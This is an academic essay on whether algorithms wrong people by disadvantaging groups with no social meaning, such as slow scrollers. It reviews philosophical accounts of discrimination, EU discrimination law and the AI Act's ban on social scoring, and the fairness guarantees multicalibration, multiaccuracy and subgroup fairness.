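The legal scholar Deborah Hellman holds that discrimination is wrong when it *demeans* people. To demean someone is to express that she has a lower moral status, with enough power for the message to have force. Society determines what an act expresses, so the discriminator's private thoughts do not matter. An act can also demean someone without causing her any loss.

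In *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?*, Reinhardt retells one of Hellman's examples. In South African prisons under apartheid, the authorities made black prisoners wear shorts while others wore long trousers. Shorts suited the climate, but in the British tradition small boys wore them, so the rule treated black men as children.

Reinhardt argues that this account suits algorithms well. People can be demeaned without knowing it, which matters when they cannot see how a program has sorted them. Nobody has to intend the insult either, so the account can cover patterns that emerge from the data and that no developer wanted.

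Both points fit the lender, but they do not show that it has demeaned Ruth. People who scroll slowly have not historically been held in contempt, and a lender that refuses them for it expresses no view of their worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the same of an employer who fires people by the number of syllables in their surname. Hellman's account is more useful against a predictor that uses innocent-looking features to pick out people of one race. For an ad hoc group, it would leave a serious loss unexplained, because the lender would not have demeaned Ruth even if she lost her home as a result of the refusal.

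This could change if scroll speed became well known as a sign of unreliability and people began to look down on slow scrollers. But by then, slow scrollers would be starting to become a socially salient group.

Eidelson thinks social meaning has no moral weight of its own. A tourist who innocently uses a local slur, and hurts no one, has broken a convention but has hardly done wrong. If Eidelson is right, the demeaning account depends on harm or disrespect even in the cases it seems to explain best.

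### Unequal social relations

On a *relational* account, discrimination is wrong because it fails to treat people as equal members of society. Moreau, who developed a detailed version, describes three ways this can happen.

One is *subordination*, in which a group has less power and a worse reputation than other groups, and institutions are set up around other people's needs. She applies this only to socially salient groups, so it does not cover slow scrollers.

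Another is a loss of *deliberative freedom*, the freedom to decide how to live without having to treat a trait such as one's race as a drawback. A woman who plans her route home or her career around other people's prejudice lacks this freedom. Ruth does not know that her scrolling matters, so she does not plan around it. If the lender told her, she might start to watch how she moved through every form she filled in. Oddly, a secret rule restricts this freedom less than a public one, although secrecy also prevents Ruth from challenging the rule.

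The remaining way is to deny someone a *basic good*, meaning something she needs to be, and to be seen as, a full participant in society. This is the most promising argument for slow scrollers. One refused loan probably doesn't deny someone a basic good, but being unable to borrow from anyone might, as might being unable to open a bank account. The Oxford Internet Institute uses a similar argument to defend protection for algorithmic groups. These groups may have no history of oppression, but their members can still lose access to education, health care and jobs.

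According to Wachter, Moreau herself thinks that denying basic goods to a random set of people with nothing in common can be wrong, and can fail to recognise them as equals, but is not wrongful discrimination in the legal sense. Some critics argue that a good counts as basic only because lacking it lowers people's social position. If they are right, this part of her account depends on subordination and no longer helps a group without social salience.

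Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Wrongful Discrimination*, compares accounts based on harm, disrespect and unequal social relations. He concludes that each explains some standard cases of direct discrimination but does less well with algorithms, implicit bias and indirect discrimination. He doubts that any single account can explain every case. He is concerned with discrimination between socially salient groups, as when a hiring program disadvantages women, so the finding does not directly concern people like Ruth. But the disrespect and relational accounts explain even less when the group has no social standing. The harm account does not have this added problem, because it does not depend on the group having a social identity.

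### Systematic disadvantage

One proposal avoids the choice between salience and no restriction at all. It allows that a group with no social meaning can suffer discrimination, but only if its disadvantage is systematic. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Algorithms may disadvantage people through categories that mean little or nothing to anyone, such as being born on a Tuesday.
2. The word *discrimination* fits such a case when the group's disadvantage is systematic.
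3. At present, no one has the information to show that this is true of any algorithmic group.
4. Without that information, it is difficult to protect such groups, because no one knows which ones need it.
5. Organisations should therefore prevent algorithms from disadvantaging particular individuals disproportionately.

The argument depends on what counts as systematic. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a systematic disadvantage as one that follows predictable lines in several important areas of life. Slow scrollers would face one if banks, landlords and employers all marked them down, but not if only one lender refused them.

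Hinsch's view of discrimination supports this requirement. He argues that if only one employer rejected women, it would treat them unfairly, but they could easily find work elsewhere. In his view, the specific wrong of discrimination arises when many or nearly all employers do the same. Many people would find this too strict, since it implies that a lone sexist employer does not discriminate. His view is more plausible for traits like scroll speed, where a single refusal sends no message about the people refused and may do them little harm.

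Protecting individuals instead of groups has the clear advantage that no one has to name a group before a person can be helped. One lender might refuse Ruth a loan because of how she scrolls, another because she recently changed address and a third because her phone is old. She would be left without a loan even though no single group had suffered a systematic disadvantage. A rule that looked at what happens to each person could still help her.

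### Whether to wait for evidence

Wachter and the Oxford Internet Institute want protection for algorithmic groups now. If non-discrimination law is meant to stop people from losing access to important goods for bad reasons, it should not matter that the group is new.

Hinsch gives this position some support. He notes that scoring can define very specific groups that were not previously visible or disadvantaged, and that their members may still receive unfair scores. Unfair practices can create inequality between groups as well as deepen it. A rule that protects only groups with an established disadvantage would therefore come too late to protect the first people affected. He also warns that it is circular to explain discrimination as the wrongful treatment of groups that suffer discrimination.

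But Hinsch sides with the individualists, and finds it puzzling that anyone could treat a group unfairly while treating every member fairly. He calls a practice discriminatory if it tracks personal characteristics and imposes unreasonable burdens on the people who have them. A burden can be unreasonable because the score does not justify it, or because it is disproportionate even though the score is sound. Ruth could make the first complaint if slow scrollers default at 4% rather than 10%, but would have to make the second if they do default at 10%.

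The lack of evidence about systematic disadvantage is a weaker reason for waiting than it may seem, because slow scrollers do not know of one another and there would probably be little evidence even if the problem existed. The number of possible groups counts against adding new ones to a legal list, but not against requiring organisations to search for those they misjudge.

Protecting individuals also misses losses that are small for each person but large in total. Suppose an insurer overestimates the risk of 50,000 customers and charges each of them €40 a year too much. Together they lose €2 million a year, but none of them has suffered a disproportionate disadvantage, and few would complain about €40.

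One person's outcome can't reveal the error either. Even if Ruth would have repaid her loan, her risk of default could still have been 10%, since nine in ten people with that risk repay. The lender could discover that it had overestimated the risk only by lending to some slow scrollers and counting how many defaulted. So even if the complaint is Ruth's alone, she would need evidence about other slow scrollers to prove it.

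## Why discrimination law misses these groups, and the argument from lost control

Even with evidence about other slow scrollers, Ruth would struggle to bring a discrimination claim against the lender. Under most European discrimination law, she would have to connect the refusal to a *protected ground*, meaning an attribute that the law protects. Scroll speed is not a protected ground, and we have assumed that it does not correlate with one.

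### Closed and open lists

A *closed list* contains every ground that a law protects. The European Union's Employment Equality Directive lists four: religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Other directives cover ethnic origin and sex. An employer who rejects someone on a listed ground breaks the law unless an exception applies, such as when the job genuinely requires a certain characteristic. Rejecting people because they were born on a Tuesday is not direct discrimination under these directives.

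A fully *open* provision lists no grounds. Article 20 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees that everyone is equal before the law, so in theory a court could examine any difference in treatment. A *semi-closed list* gives examples of grounds and leaves room for others. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits discrimination on any ground "such as" sex, race or religion, and its list ends with "other status".

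| Type of list | Example | Could a slow scroller bring a claim? |
|--|--|--|
| Closed | EU equality directives | Only by showing a link to a listed ground |
| Semi-closed | Article 14 of the Convention | Possibly, if judges accept scroll speed as a further ground |
| Open | Article 20 of the Charter | In theory, yes |

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that the European Court of Human Rights interprets "other status" in light of the listed examples, so the phrase does not cover every difference in treatment. The court also demands much stronger reasons for unequal treatment based on ethnicity or sex than for most other distinctions.

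With a closed list, companies know in advance what they may not do, and elected lawmakers decide what goes on it. But lawmakers are slow to add grounds, and a company can often find another criterion that has the same effect. Under an open provision, judges can respond to a new kind of unfairness immediately, but companies cannot easily predict what judges will accept. Courts may also have to hear trivial complaints, such as one about a slight difference in tax between owners of different cars.

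### What indirect discrimination can reach

The EU directives also prohibit indirect discrimination, which extends their protection to many proxies. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, explains that a claimant need not prove intent to discriminate, because the legal test is the effect of a practice.

This would help in the version of the electricity company's case where most customers who pay the high deposit have dark skin and 95% of the neighbours who pay the low one are white. A customer could use these figures to show a disproportionate effect, and the company would then have to justify its policy.

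Claimants often cannot get such figures. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a bank whose website automatically refuses a woman a loan. She cannot see whether the bank refuses a larger share of women than of men, and the bank may not know either. Even if she proves that it does, the bank can argue that it has a legitimate aim and that its method is proportionate. This defence depends on all the circumstances, so neither side can be sure whether it will succeed.

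In the other version of the electricity case, the group is a cross-section of the country. Better evidence would not help there because there is no indirect discrimination.

The directives also leave out poverty. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe an American online store that charged more in rural areas, where customers had few other shops nearby. Americans in large cities are richer on average, so the people who paid more tended to be poorer. The same pricing in Europe would breach the directives only if it also disadvantaged a group the directives protect, such as an ethnic minority.

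The EU's Court of Justice has been unwilling to add grounds to the directives, as several judgments reviewed by Wachter show. It declined to treat sickness as a separate ground in 2006 and obesity in 2014, although obesity may be protected when it amounts to a disability. In 2016 it ruled against David Parris, who had sued Trinity College Dublin over a pension scheme. The scheme paid a pension to a surviving civil partner only if the couple had formed their partnership before the member turned 60, but civil partnerships were not yet legal when Parris reached that age. The court would not combine age and sexual orientation into a new category when neither ground established discrimination by itself.

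Wachter concludes that a court this cautious about people with obvious disadvantages is unlikely to protect video gamers or dog owners, let alone groups that nobody can describe.

### A list that judges can extend

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius recommend a semi-closed list of grounds combined with an open possibility of justification. If someone challenged an algorithm's criterion, the organisation using it would have to show that the criterion was necessary for a legitimate aim and did not impose a disproportionate burden. The electricity company could easily defend its aim of avoiding unpaid bills, but it would have more trouble justifying a €1,000 deposit when its expected loss was €50.

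The main advantage is that customers could challenge the use of their car model or postcode directly, without first linking it to ethnicity or sex. Alice, who has never missed a payment, could also argue that the company treats her like customers who disappear, although her case is different. The listed examples would still give companies and judges some guidance. Judges could come to treat poverty as a suspect reason for unequal treatment, since Article 14 already mentions property and social origin.

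In general, Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius would also like the law to list typical exceptions. They drop this idea for algorithms because organisations use them to set prices, direct police patrols, select job applicants and diagnose diseases, and no legislature could anticipate every acceptable use.

The semi-closed list in Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights applies only in connection with another Convention right, and a similar list in Article 21 of the EU Charter applies only when EU law is being implemented. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore want countries to adopt general clauses that people can use against both public bodies and companies. They oppose a separate equal-treatment law for AI.

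Their proposal would improve on a closed list, but it might not help Ruth. If judges require a new ground to resemble the listed ones, her claim could fail before the lender has to justify anything. If judges do not require this, the list works much like an open one and leaves companies with the uncertainty that Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius hoped to reduce. They accept that their system offers less legal certainty than a closed list.

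Mann and Matzner (2020), in *Challenging Algorithmic Profiling*, also favour protection that does not depend on specific grounds. They use the term *emergent discrimination* for disadvantage based on complex combinations of data that may have no direct relation to a protected ground. For example, a program might systematically disadvantage people with a certain browsing history, make of computer and taste in bands.

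Mann and Matzner argue that discrimination law does more than protect people from errors, since it sometimes forbids organisations to act on real differences. For example, an employer may not reject a woman because she might become pregnant, even if pregnancy would be costly for the business. They are replying to the objection that a program that works well only picks up real differences between people, and that if it gets someone wrong, this is an individual error and not discrimination.

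This is a good reply, but it leaves open which real differences organisations should ignore. Mann and Matzner suggest looking at how a classification affects people's position in society. If a program keeps selecting the same travellers for extra screening, they lose time and also come under suspicion. This test is more useful for airport security than for a loan refusal that only the applicant sees.

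### Three routes that Wachter rejects

Wachter asks whether the reasons behind discrimination law could justify protecting algorithmic groups, even if the current rules do not. She considers what protected grounds have in common, why discrimination is wrong, and what the law is trying to achieve.

Protected grounds are often either traits that people cannot change, such as ethnicity, or fundamental choices, such as religion, and owning a dog is neither. These grounds are also commonly said to be irrelevant to the decision, but Wachter thinks this explanation cannot work for AI, because a predictor can make almost anything relevant. If people who like the colour green repay their loans more often, a lender has a reason to ask about colours. Scholars also look for severe and lasting disadvantage in several areas of life, or for social salience. An algorithmic group may exist only briefly, and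 membership does not follow people from the bank to the landlord as their sex or ethnicity does.

However, the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which Wachter mentions, does not fit this pattern. It prohibits employers and health insurers from discriminating based on genetic information, although people with genetic predispositions are not a traditionally stigmatised group. The Act restricts the use of a kind of information, so lawmakers did not have to list every group that might share a gene. They could restrict the use of scroll speed in the same way. Wachter's criteria therefore describe most protected grounds without limiting what lawmakers can protect.

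Her argument about moral wrongness is less convincing. She claims that theories of wrongful discrimination all involve an assumption that some people are superior to others. A program has no such attitude, and the staff who use it usually just want better predictions. But on a harm-based account, refusing Ruth can be wrong even if nobody considers her inferior.

Many scholars think the law aims to reduce inequality between groups, such as women and men. That aim requires comparing a group with one that fares better. Ruth can compare herself with fast scrollers, but if a predictor combines several hundred inputs and changes regularly, there may be no stable group to compare with. Wachter concludes that algorithmic groups do not fit this aim either.

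She finds that most scholars, whatever they think discrimination law is ultimately for, accept that it should protect people's freedom to shape their own lives and their access to goods such as education, work, housing and credit. An algorithm can threaten these even when it does not target a recognised group, and her own theory starts from this point.

### Losing control over the criteria

People plan their lives around the criteria that others will use to judge them. A student who wants to go to university knows that grades matter and can work to improve them. Wachter argues that criteria support this kind of planning when they have four qualities:

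- **Stability:** They stay much the same for long enough that people can prepare.
- **Transparency:** People can find out what counts.
- **Empirical coherence:** The criterion has a proven, or at least intuitive, link to what the decision is about.
- **Ethical and normative acceptability:** Using the criterion is consistent with the law and social norms.

She thinks AI makes these standards practically impossible to meet. Lenders and employers have used criteria that few applicants would think of, such as whether someone fills in a form with capital letters or which browser they use to apply for a job.

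Wachter calls the result *artificial immutability*. People cannot change their age, and in practice they cannot change many of the characteristics that algorithms use either, although the reason is different. She identifies five sources of the problem:

- **Opacity:** An applicant does not know which group she is in, what defines it or how it affects the decision.
- **Vagueness:** A bank tells her that her Facebook friends matter, but not which friends help or how much they count.
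- **Instability:** The model changes before she can adapt to it.
- **Involuntariness and invisibility:** A program for job interviews records her eye movements or heartbeat, which she cannot control and may not know it is recording.
- **Lack of a social concept:** The group has no meaning in ordinary language, as with a pattern of pixels, so she cannot tell what leaving it would involve.

In Wachter's view, decisions about important goods should depend only on characteristics that people can control, although exceptions are possible. This view explains a part of Ruth's complaint that the other accounts leave unexplained. She had repaid two loans and could reasonably expect this to help her, but she had no way to know that scrolling faster would help too. This part of her complaint is the same whether slow scrollers default at 10%, as the lender predicts, or at 4%.

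### Harmless decisions, dog owners and disclosure

If a lack of control were always wrong, the theory would imply that some harmless decisions are wrong. Suppose a bank's website secretly shows larger text to people who scroll slowly. They cannot plan around the rule, but nobody loses anything. Wachter need not condemn the bank, because she is concerned with access to important goods. She also states that calling a characteristic immutable leaves open whether using it is justified.

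The case is harder when the decision matters. Suppose a hospital uses pixel patterns in patients' scans to decide whom to treat first. Patients cannot control these patterns and have no words for them, but few people would want the hospital to stop if the system saved lives. Wachter allows exceptions when a characteristic is clearly connected to the decision, such as good eyesight for pilots. The hospital could probably claim an exception, but it would depend on how well the system works and what it is for. A lack of control is therefore a good reason to demand a justification, but it rarely settles whether the justification succeeds.

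The theory of artificial immutability covers dog owners as long as the bank hides that it counts dogs against them. If the bank publishes a clear and stable rule, dog ownership becomes a choice that people understand and can change. Wachter would then ask whether it is reasonable to expect them to give up their dogs, which is a sensible question that artificial immutability does not help answer. A bank could avoid much of the argument by openly announcing a silly rule, and a critic would then have to rely on the requirements of empirical coherence and acceptability.

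The five sources describe the system and the data it collects, so they also leave out how hard it is for a person to change what they do. An insurer might tell its customers exactly how much each late journey adds to their premium. A driver who goes out at night to see friends can stay at home, but one who works night shifts may have to change jobs.

Wachter does not think transparency alone is enough, because telling an applicant about eye-tracking software does not give her control over her eyes. In *AI and anti-discrimination law*, a response to Wachter's work, Brand (2022) adds that an explanation can be accurate without being a good reason, as when a lender refuses someone because of her internet browser.

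The browser example also shows that giving applicants control can make prediction harder. If the lender announced its rule, applicants could switch browsers in a minute, and browser choice would soon be of little use for predicting who repays. Lenders therefore have a reason to hide the criteria that are easiest to change. If they had to publish all their criteria, they would probably rely more on ones that are hard to change, such as a long record of repayment. This could help Ruth, but not someone who has never had the chance to borrow.

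Wachter proposes a "right to reasonable inferences", which she developed with Brent Mittelstadt. Before using a system for important decisions, an organisation would have to show that its data are an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant to the decision, and that the data and methods are accurate and reliable. People could also challenge the result afterwards. The accuracy requirement could help groups about whom a model's inferences are wrong, and the requirement for acceptable data could help even people about whom they are correct, because those people could argue that a lender should not use scroll speed at all. Mann and Matzner object that the proposal does not specifically address unequal treatment or discriminatory outcomes.

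### The EU ban on social scoring

The ban on *social scoring* in Article 5 of the EU AI Act already covers groups without listing them. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the ban concerns AI systems that evaluate or classify "natural persons or groups of persons over a certain period of time" based on social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics.

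The score must also lead to unfavourable treatment that either occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour. None of these conditions requires a protected attribute. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the law's introductory text gives "the exclusion of certain groups" as one reason for the ban.

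The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and carries fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Evans and Nance in *Prohibited Practices under the AI Act*. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 added two unrelated bans but left the existing ones in place, as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. It also postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. So Ruth's lender does not have to meet those duties yet, but the ban on social scoring already applies to it.

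The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) offer an official interpretation of the AI Act's bans, but they are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #24* describes the Commission's reading as broad and notes that it requires case-by-case assessment. A system that falls outside the bans can still be illegal under other laws, such as data protection law.

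The rule might apply to the electricity company if it used AI to set its deposits. The company uses people's cars and postcodes to decide how far to trust them to pay an electricity bill, which is arguably an unrelated context, and the deposit is far larger than the expected loss. But the company could reply that it looked at customers' details only once and did not evaluate them over a period of time.

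Ruth's lender could make the same reply, because it recorded her scrolling during a single application. It also used the data in the context where it collected them, so she would have to show that the refusal was unjustified or disproportionate.

Night drivers meet the condition about time, because insurers record their journeys for months. But driving data are closely related to car insurance, so the ban would probably apply only if the surcharge was unjustified or disproportionate to how they drive. A surcharge that reflected their real risk would be easier to defend than one based on an overestimate.

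## What multicalibration guarantees

Multicalibration limits errors such as overestimating night drivers' risk, without anyone having to decide first which groups to check. It requires a predictor to be at least approximately calibrated within every group that a chosen family of rules can pick out.

### A score that is right overall and by sex

Suppose a lender gives 1,000 applicants the same estimated risk of default, 0.20, and 200 of them would default if they got a loan. The score is calibrated. But 100 of the applicants work night shifts, and only 8 of these would default. The other 900 would produce 192 defaults. If half the night-shift workers are women, the figures might look like this:

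| Applicants with a score of 0.20 | Number | Defaults | Default rate |
|--|--|--|--|
| Women | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Men | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Night-shift workers | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 192 | 21.3% |

The lender refuses anyone with a score above 0.15, so it refuses all the night-shift workers, although their default rate is about half that. A regulator who checked the score for women and for men would find nothing wrong. Adding night-shift workers to the list of groups to check would solve the problem, but someone would have to think of them first.

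*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration to deal with this weakness. In its example, some of a lender's applicants belong to a financially disadvantaged community where repayment is unlikely on average. A learning algorithm that maximises the lender's returns may concentrate on distinguishing between other applicants, where there is more to gain, and predict the same low chance of repayment for everyone in the community. Even if that prediction matches the community's true average, it hurts the members who are likely to repay.

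### The definition

The definition has four ingredients. To keep the example simple, we assume that every night-shift worker has the same true probability of default.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|--|--|--|
| p* | A person's true probability of the outcome, given all the information available to the predictor | 0.08 for each night-shift worker |
| C | The class of groups in which the predictor must be calibrated | Includes night-shift workers |
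| α | The tolerance, meaning the calibration error allowed in a group | 0.05 |
| γ | The smallest share of the population that a group in C may have | 0.05, or 50 applicants |

Take a group S from the class C. A predictor is *α-calibrated* on S if there is a part of S, called S′, that contains at least a share 1 − α of its members and in which, for every score v,

−α ≤ v − m(v) ≤ α

where m(v) is the average p* of the people in S′ with score v. The predictor is *α-multicalibrated* on C if it is α-calibrated on every group in C. The minimum size γ is a condition on C, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues need in order to show that an algorithm can find such a predictor from a limited amount of data.

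For every group in C, once a small fraction of its members is set aside, the remaining members who share a score must have an average true probability close to that score.

With a tolerance of 0.05, the lender's predictor fails this check because its score for night-shift workers is 0.12 too high. To pass, a predictor that gave all of them the same score could score them no higher than 0.13, and the lender would then accept them. With a tolerance of 0.10, that score could be as high as 0.18, and the lender could still refuse all of them. A small tolerance can therefore be too loose for a particular cut-off.

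The guarantee sets aside a fraction of each group because some scores are rare within a group. If only three night-shift workers have a score of 0.37, their outcomes provide almost no evidence about whether 0.37 is right. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore divide the scale from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and exempt those that contain very few of the group's members. With ten intervals, a tolerance of 0.05 and a group of 2,000, they would exempt any interval with fewer than 10 people. Together, the exempt intervals would contain fewer than 100 people, or less than 5% of the group, but the guarantee for this group does not limit how wrong those people's scores are.

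Nobody can observe p*, so a lender has to use outcomes. In a large group, the share of people who default will usually be close to their average true probability. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) points out that nobody can tell from outcomes whether individual probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1, since everything might be determined in advance. Multicalibration does not require an answer to this question, because it only concerns averages over groups.

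### Small errors in a large population

The definition averages each error over the people it affects, not over the whole population. Dwork and colleagues explain why. Suppose a predictor gives each person one of 20 scores at random, so about 5% of the population has each score. If we averaged the errors at each score over the whole population, even the largest possible error would be only about 0.05. The predictor would meet a tolerance of 0.05 without using any information about anyone.

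More recent work often adds up the errors across all scores, which closes this loophole, but still weights them by population share. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) defines a group's error as the sum of its errors at each score, each multiplied by the share of the population that belongs to the group and has that score. The predictor's overall error is the largest group error. By this measure, the error for night-shift workers is 0.12 × 0.10, or 0.012, so the lender's original predictor would pass with a limit of 0.05. Holding a group of this size, with a single score, to the earlier tolerance of 0.05 would require a limit of 0.005.

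*Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) proposes a compromise in which each group is weighted roughly by the square root of its size. An error affecting the other 900 applicants would then count three times as much as an equally large error affecting the 100 night-shift workers, rather than nine times. All these measures are called multicalibration, so a lender that reports a low multicalibration error shows little about small groups unless it also reports how it weighted them.

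### Groups that a rule can find

The class C does not have to be a list that someone wrote. It can consist of all the groups that a certain kind of rule can pick out from the recorded features. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues mention three kinds:

- **Conjunctions** require several features at once, such as "works nights, rents, has no credit card and changed address last year".
- **Small decision trees** ask a few questions in turn, and the next question can depend on the last answer. A tree could pick out people who either work nights and rent, or work days and have just changed job.
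- **Circuits of bounded size** combine features through a limited number of "and", "or" and "not" steps. If the limit is generous enough, they can pick out any group that a computer could identify in a reasonable time.

With 30 yes-or-no features, there are 472,760 conjunctions of up to four features. The lender only has to choose the features and the kind of rule, and nobody has to review the resulting groups or decide which matter. The rules need not include race, sex or any other protected attribute. Not every group will be large enough, but a conjunction of four unrelated features, each shared by half the population, still covers about 6% of people.

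The groups also overlap. Each applicant fits 31,930 of those conjunctions, and the guarantee applies to her as a member of each group that meets the minimum size. Correcting the scores for renters may undo a correction for night-shift workers, so the lender cannot simply correct one group after another, as *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) points out, and needs a special learning algorithm instead.

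If the lender does not record working hours, no rule can use them. But a rule based on other features may still pick out mostly night-shift workers, for example because they tend to apply in the early morning. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) tested a related method in *Multiaccuracy* and found that it could improve accuracy for groups such as Black women without data on race or gender, as long as other features correlated with those traits.

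A multicalibrated predictor can also make only coarse distinctions between people, because it need not reflect differences within a group that no rule in C detects. Suppose half the night-shift workers have a true probability of 0.02 and the other half 0.14. A score of 0.08 for all of them is calibrated for the group as a whole. If C contains a rule that separates the two halves, the predictor must score them differently, at least when the tolerance is below 0.06. Without such a rule, it may give them all 0.08.

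### Why not protect every group

If C contained every possible group, the predictor would have to be right about almost every person. Suppose C contained all groups with at least 1% of the applicants. The applicants whose scores are more than α above their true probability p* would then have to make up less than 1% of the total. Otherwise they would be a group in C, and the predictor would fail on that group because every score in it is too high by more than α. The same argument applies to scores that are too low, so more than 98% of applicants would need a score within α of p*.

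A lender can achieve this from a limited number of past loans only if the true probabilities follow a pattern it can learn. If they followed no pattern, the lender would have to see nearly everyone's outcome before it could make the predictions.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who waits for the outcomes and then presents a group that did better than predicted. The learning algorithm may have underestimated these people, or they may just have been lucky. An auditor can always produce such a group by collecting the borrowers who repaid after being given a 20% chance of repaying. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) make a similar observation in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* about programs that sort people into two categories. Anyone could accuse an imperfect program of unfairness to the people it misclassified, taken as a group.

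Hébert-Johnson and colleagues respond that a predictor should be calibrated on every group that someone could have identified efficiently from the data in advance, and only on those groups. If the lender records working hours, this includes night-shift workers, even if no one has thought of them as a group. It excludes the group of people who happened to repay, because no one could have efficiently identified them from the data in advance.

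This is a reasonable limit on what a lender can be expected to know, but it makes the guarantee depend on a technical choice. A group defined by five features may fall outside a class of four-feature conjunctions, even though its members have the same complaint as anyone else whose risk the lender overestimates.

### Multiaccuracy and the versions in between

*Multiaccuracy*, a weaker guarantee, requires only that each group's average score be close to its average true probability. It would rule out the lender's original predictor, because night-shift workers had an average score of 0.20 but an average true probability of 0.08.

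But suppose a new predictor gives half the night-shift workers a score of 0 and the other half 0.16, at random. The average is now 0.08, as it should be. Because the split is random, the average is also about right in any large subgroup, such as night-shift workers who rent. The lender still refuses the 50 people with a score of 0.16, although they are no riskier than the 50 it accepts. Multicalibration rules out this predictor because only 8% of the workers with a score of 0.16 default, not 16%.

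Dwork and colleagues explain the difference with an audit. An auditor receives two sets of files on past applicants. One set contains the real outcomes, and the other contains outcomes that a computer simulated according to the predictor's scores. The auditor applies simple tests to tell which set is real. With the lender's original predictor, the auditor can tell by counting the night-shift workers who default, because there are 8 in the real files and about 20 in the simulated ones.

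With the random predictor, both sets contain about 8 defaults, so this test can't tell them apart and the predictor passes. But if the files include the scores, the auditor can count defaults among night-shift workers with a score of 0.16, and will find 4 in the real files and about 8 in the simulated ones. Dwork and colleagues prove that, for a certain class of tests, multiaccuracy is essentially equivalent to passing all the tests that ignore the scores, and multicalibration to passing all those that use them.

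Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, define a series of guarantees between these two. Multiaccuracy is degree 1. Degree 2 adds the requirement that the average of

score × (outcome − score)

be close to zero in every group. For the random predictor, this average is half of 0.16 × (0.08 − 0.16), or −0.0064, so the predictor fails if the tolerance is small enough. Gopalan and colleagues prove that under exact degree-2 multicalibration, the scores in a group cannot vary more than the true probabilities do. Since all the night-shift workers have the same true probability, they would all have to get the same score.

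Degree 2 can still miss errors that cancel out across different scores. Consider another group, with equal numbers of people at three scores:

| Score | True default rate | Error | Score × error |
|--|--|--|--|
| 0.10 | 0.13 | +0.03 | +0.003 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | −0.06 | −0.012 |
| 0.30 | 0.33 | +0.03 | +0.009 |
| Sum | | 0 | 0 |

Both sums are zero, so the predictor satisfies degree 2 exactly on this group. But the lender refuses the people in the middle row even though their true rate is below its cut-off of 0.15. Degree 3, which also weights the errors by the square of the score, would detect the problem. So would full multicalibration with a tolerance of 0.05, because it checks each score separately.

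The main attraction of the weaker versions is that they need less data and computation. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) studies another compromise, which combines multiaccuracy in every group with ordinary calibration for the population as a whole. It finds that multiaccuracy alone is rather weak as a basis for learning, and that adding overall calibration makes it much stronger with little extra data or computation. The paper is mainly about what a learning algorithm can do with such a predictor. For the people in a particular group, the combination guarantees less than full multicalibration, because the predictor can still be wrong about them at a given score if opposite errors about other people with that score cancel out the errors about them.

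### Subgroup fairness and gerrymandering

At about the same time, Kearns and colleagues developed another way to protect large numbers of subgroups. Their method limits how far a group's treatment may differ from everyone else's, rather than checking whether scores are accurate. They named the problem it addresses *fairness gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to produce a desired result.

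In their example, a program considers a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. It accepts every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else. With 100 people in each group, the result is:

| | Men | Women | Acceptance rate |
|--|--|--|--|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |

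The program rejects every Black woman and every white man. It still looks fair on race and on sex, because it accepts half of each group when men, women, Black people and white people are counted separately. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018) reports that, on real data, programs that researchers had made as accurate as possible while treating people equally on each single attribute were still substantially unfair to subgroups.

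*Subgroup fairness* multiplies a group's share of the population by the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate, and requires the product to stay below a fixed limit for every group in a class. For Black women, the product is 0.25 × 0.50, or 0.125, which would exceed a limit of 0.05. Kearns and colleagues also define a version for *false positive rates*. In lending, the false positive rate could be the share of people refused among those who would have repaid.

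Either subgroup fairness or multicalibration can hold while the other fails. The lender in the first example refuses all 1,000 applicants, so night-shift workers have the same acceptance rate and false positive rate as everyone else. The lender therefore satisfies subgroup fairness among these applicants, although it refuses 100 people whose risk is well below its cut-off.

In the gerrymandering example, a multicalibrated predictor would have to give all four groups roughly the same score if they repaid equally often. If Black men and white women repaid more often than the others, the predictor could give them better scores, and the lender could accept only them. Subgroup fairness based on acceptance rates would still forbid this.

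Kearns and colleagues define their groups only by protected attributes, such as combinations of race, sex and disability, and assume that an auditor may not see any other features. Their mathematics would work equally well for groups defined by working hours or scroll speed. But for such ad hoc groups, it is easier to defend requiring a lender to estimate each group's risk correctly than requiring it to accept every group at the same rate.

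### Rain in two cities

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a deliberately artificial example to explain why they do not require equal error rates. A year ahead, a forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten winter days and city B a 20% chance. It then rains on eight of those days in A and two in B, so her forecasts are perfectly calibrated in both cities.

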